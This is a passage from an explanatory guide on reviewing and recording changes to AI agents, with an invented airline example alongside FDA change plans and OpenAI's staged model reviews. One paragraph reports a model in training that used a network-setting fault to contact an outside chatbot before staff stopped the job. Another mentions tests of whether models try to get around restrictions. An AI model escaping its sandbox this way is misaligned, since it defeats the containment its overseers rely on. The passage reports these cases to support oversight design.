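
The rule is a good minimum, but the airline needs more. The rule doesn't include the number of later uses, and it accounts for the severity of harm only through σ_min. A prompt that is easy to restore can still cause a cancellation that nobody can reverse, so the airline should have a person review changes that affect such actions, even when both conditions hold. Wang and Qi derived the rule from a single platform they had already built, and prompt edits were the only changes they tested from start to finish.

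### Approving a plan or approving each step

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar question with AI in medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it describe certain future changes in an application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make those changes without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

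- A description of the planned modifications, which must be specific and keep the device within its intended use.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, evaluating the result and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together.

For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds a stated share of strokes. If a retrained version misses that target, the company records the failure and doesn't release the version. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application, as does a significant change to the plan itself.

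OpenAI reviews each model as more people gain access to it, a procedure the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three stages. During research, the model runs in a closed environment without internet access. Staff then use it in their daily work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Finally, the public gets access. Before the model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

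OpenAI checks a model differently at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Before staff use a model, the company tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, the company adds more evaluations, has outsiders test the most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use.

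| | FDA change plan | OpenAI stage review |
|---|---|---|
| What receives approval | A kind of change, before anyone makes it | One model, before its next stage |
| Who decides | An outside regulator | The company, with oversight by a board committee |
| Where it fits | Narrow updates that recur | Changes whose effects are hard to predict |
| Main weakness | Someone has to foresee the change and its risks | The company that wants to release the model also judges it |

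Even with stages, people still need to react quickly. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a fault in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has since built a control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control would have saved little time if people spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do.

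OpenAI is also still developing its written evidence. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based risk arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

The airline could combine the two approaches by approving a class of changes in advance, such as rewordings that leave the confirmation rule and the tools alone, along with the tests and limits each change must meet. The proposer could then release these changes to a small group of customers without waiting for a reviewer. A change to when the agent may refund money would fall outside the class and go to a human reviewer.

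### Excessive checks and exceptions

The delay from further testing can outweigh the benefit of greater confidence. Suppose the airline expects to use a prompt for twelve months, and one more month of tests would raise its confidence from 97% to 99%. With the gain of 1 and harm of 3 used above, the expected value rises from 0.88 to 0.96. But testing would leave only eleven months of use, and 0.96 × 11/12 is 0.88, so the extra month would add no value. If the harm were 30, the same month would raise the value from 0.07 to about 0.63 and would be worthwhile.

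Heavy requirements can also change how people work. If every release takes a month to approve, engineers have a reason to put ten changes into one release, which makes it harder to find the one that causes trouble. They may describe a risky edit as a minor one. The airline should therefore drop checks that have never affected a decision, after planting a few faults to confirm that the checks can catch them.

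Some cases still need an exception. If customers are losing money because of a fault, the airline can't wait for 600 new tasks before it installs a repair. A named person who is accountable for the possible harm should approve the exception, never the proposer or an engineer whose target depends on the release. The approver should limit it to one change, list the missing checks, and set a date when it expires unless someone completes them. Saving the old version takes seconds, so nobody should be able to waive that step. Returning to an established version should need no prior approval, because delay prolongs the harm.

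OpenAI's arrangement shows why it matters who can overrule whom. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. These requests show that the committee can intervene, but they don't establish whether it does so often enough.

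The airline should count its exceptions. If most changes need one, the ordinary procedure is too heavy or people have stopped taking it seriously.

### The record that makes reuse safe

An engineer who finds "asking for confirmation helps" in a shared library two years from now can't tell whether it applies to a new agent. The review file contains much of what this engineer needs, but it was written to support a single decision. A permanent record also has to help people notice when the finding stops being true and identify everything that depends on it.

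| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Prompt 14, with the full text and the difference from prompt 13 |
| Evidence | 600 new tasks, gain of 5 points (2 to 8), with the result of every run and the version of the scorer |
| Regime | Current model, booking tools and refund rules; English |
| Failed cases | The urgent exception caused two wrong cancellations. A second model showed no clear gain on 200 tasks |
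| Approver | Head of refunds, 3 December, no exceptions granted |
| Depends on | The rule that fixes the fee when the customer first asks |
| Used by | The English-language agent; a skill for refunds |
| Re-test when | The model, tools, scorer or refund rules change, twenty later edits have gone live, or more than 6% of customers give up |

The record should describe failures in as much detail as successes. During early tests of Regimes, the loop installed edits to the agent's prompt where the evaluation never read them, so every edit scored zero and was discarded. Nakajima notes that this could have looked like convincing evidence that such edits don't work. The record should therefore include a failed attempt only with proof that the change was active during the test.

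Re-testing everything after each event would be very expensive. A quick re-test on 200 tasks could reliably detect only a gain of about 6.6 points or more, so it couldn't confirm a gain of 5. The airline can instead check whether the sentence still changes what the agent does. If the agent used to cancel without asking in 30 of 100 requests and now does so in 2, the airline can test a new model on about 50 cancellation requests with the sentence and 50 without it. If the sentence still has this effect, the airline can keep using it while the full test runs. If the new model asks first under both prompts, the sentence probably has nothing left to correct.

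The triggers should include a count of later edits, because an accurate entry can go out of date without any outside event. The one ranking change that Regimes kept had raised held-out accuracy to 85%, but later prompt edits eroded that gain and the final system scored 79%, even though the loop had detected no problem with any of those edits when it accepted them.

### Regimes' event log

Regimes keeps its record automatically. Each diagnosis, proposed repair, test result and decision to keep or discard a repair becomes an entry in an append-only event log, where old entries never change. Applying all the entries in order produces the agent's current state, so a reader can rebuild an earlier version and see which test each change passed.

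The log can show where a run went wrong. In the run that ended only one point above its starting accuracy, the five accepted prompt edits had measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points, so the useful edits had stopped after the third. Nakajima proposes a rule that would have ended the run there, but still reports the final result, because choosing the best stopping point afterwards would overstate what the loop achieved.

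Regimes also stores the answers from the models and tools it calls, so it can replay a run exactly without calling them again. A replay confirms that the recorded decisions follow from the recorded answers. It doesn't show whether a new run would give the same result, because it contains no new random draws.

The log preserves only what the system writes to it. In the two earliest runs, Regimes saved the average accuracy but not the result for each question, so nobody can now work out which questions those changes fixed or broke, even by replaying the runs. Nakajima has since added per-question results to the log. These are public, so outsiders can recalculate the statistics, but replaying the runs requires the stored model answers, which are available only on request.

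A version-control system and a text file may be enough for a small team. Nakajima did not compare the event log with a simpler record. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week experiment, the agent had to write down its reason, the exact change and the budget before each run, then add the result afterwards. It removed rejected changes from the code but kept them in the log. Starting the entry before the run makes it harder to leave out a failure. Safdar and Saadeldin report that the agent made worse decisions when they briefly dropped the fixed template to save tokens, though they give no figures.

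Their log eventually became too long for the agent to use well, so they had the agent write a short summary of what it had learned. Summaries easily lose the conditions under which a finding holds, so each line should link to the full entry, and an agent should have to open that entry before it builds on the finding.

### How wrong entries spread

Agents often use their own past work as examples, so one mistake can lead to others. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when an agent retrieved a stored run whose task resembled the current one, it tended to produce a similar output. Errors in stored runs therefore reappeared in new runs, which the agent could then store as further examples. Storing runs selectively gave better long-term results than storing everything.

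The researchers also found that a past run could look correct but be a poor example for later tasks, so checking whether it succeeded is not always enough. They used the results of those later tasks to decide which records to delete. For the airline, this means recording how often an agent fails after using a particular note, as well as whether the note came from a successful conversation. The experiments covered memories of past runs. A shared library of findings plausibly behaves the same way, but this is untested.

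Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 notes are wrong, and the agent writes each new note from three existing ones chosen at random. If one wrong source is enough to make a new note wrong, about 6% of the first new notes will be wrong. By the time the agent has 2,000 notes, about 7% of them will be wrong, up from 2%. If a wrong source misleads the agent only one time in three, the share stays at about 2%. In this model, the share of wrong notes grows when the number of sources per note, multiplied by the chance that a wrong source passes on its error, is greater than 1.

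The airline can lower that chance by checking notes before they can be used in other notes. It can also stop the agent from treating its own summaries as new evidence. Three summaries that all trace back to one conversation support a claim no better than that conversation does.

### Withdrawing a finding and what depends on it

Suppose the airline finds a fault in its tests four months later. The simulated customers always answered the agent's question, but many real customers close the chat instead. The 5-point gain is therefore unreliable. The airline keeps the original entry in the record and adds a note that withdraws the finding and explains why, so that nobody later rediscovers the result and trusts it.

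The sentence may still help, but the airline no longer has good evidence that it does. Other items can depend on the finding by containing the sentence, relying on the same faulty test, or only mentioning the finding as a reason.

| Item (invented) | Connection | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|
| English-language prompt | Contains the sentence | Restores the last established prompt and tests both again |
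| Exception for group bookings | Makes sense only with the sentence | Withdraws it too |
| Spanish-language prompt | Contains a copy, tested with the same simulated customers | Restores the old prompt; its separate test doesn't count as independent |
| Skill that asks before a refund | Cites the finding, but passed its own test with real customers | Keeps it and removes the citation |
| Notes from the past four months | The agent wrote some of them while following the sentence | Blocks them, checks them and returns the sound ones |
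| Small model trained on the conversations | May have learned the habit | Returns to the earlier weights until a person has reviewed it |
| Rule that fixes the fee at the first request | Managers adopted it partly because of the finding | Tells them, since they may have other reasons to keep it |

The airline should first prevent new uses of the finding, then follow the links from the record to everything that depends on it, directly or through another item. The links won't lead to pasted copies that nobody recorded, so it should also search all prompts and skills for the sentence and close rewordings. It should withdraw all the affected items before repairing any of them, as in Zhao and colleagues' method for agent memory. If it repaired items one at a time while the rest stayed in use, an agent could copy the error back from an item that hadn't been repaired yet.

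The airline has to start again with the original finding, then work through the edits that came after it. If it tests the group-booking exception before it knows whether the confirmation sentence will return, it may have to repeat the test. The same applies to later edits unrelated to confirmation, because the airline measured their gains on a prompt that contained the sentence. Those edits can stay in use if the complete restored prompt does well in a test, but their individual gains are provisional again.
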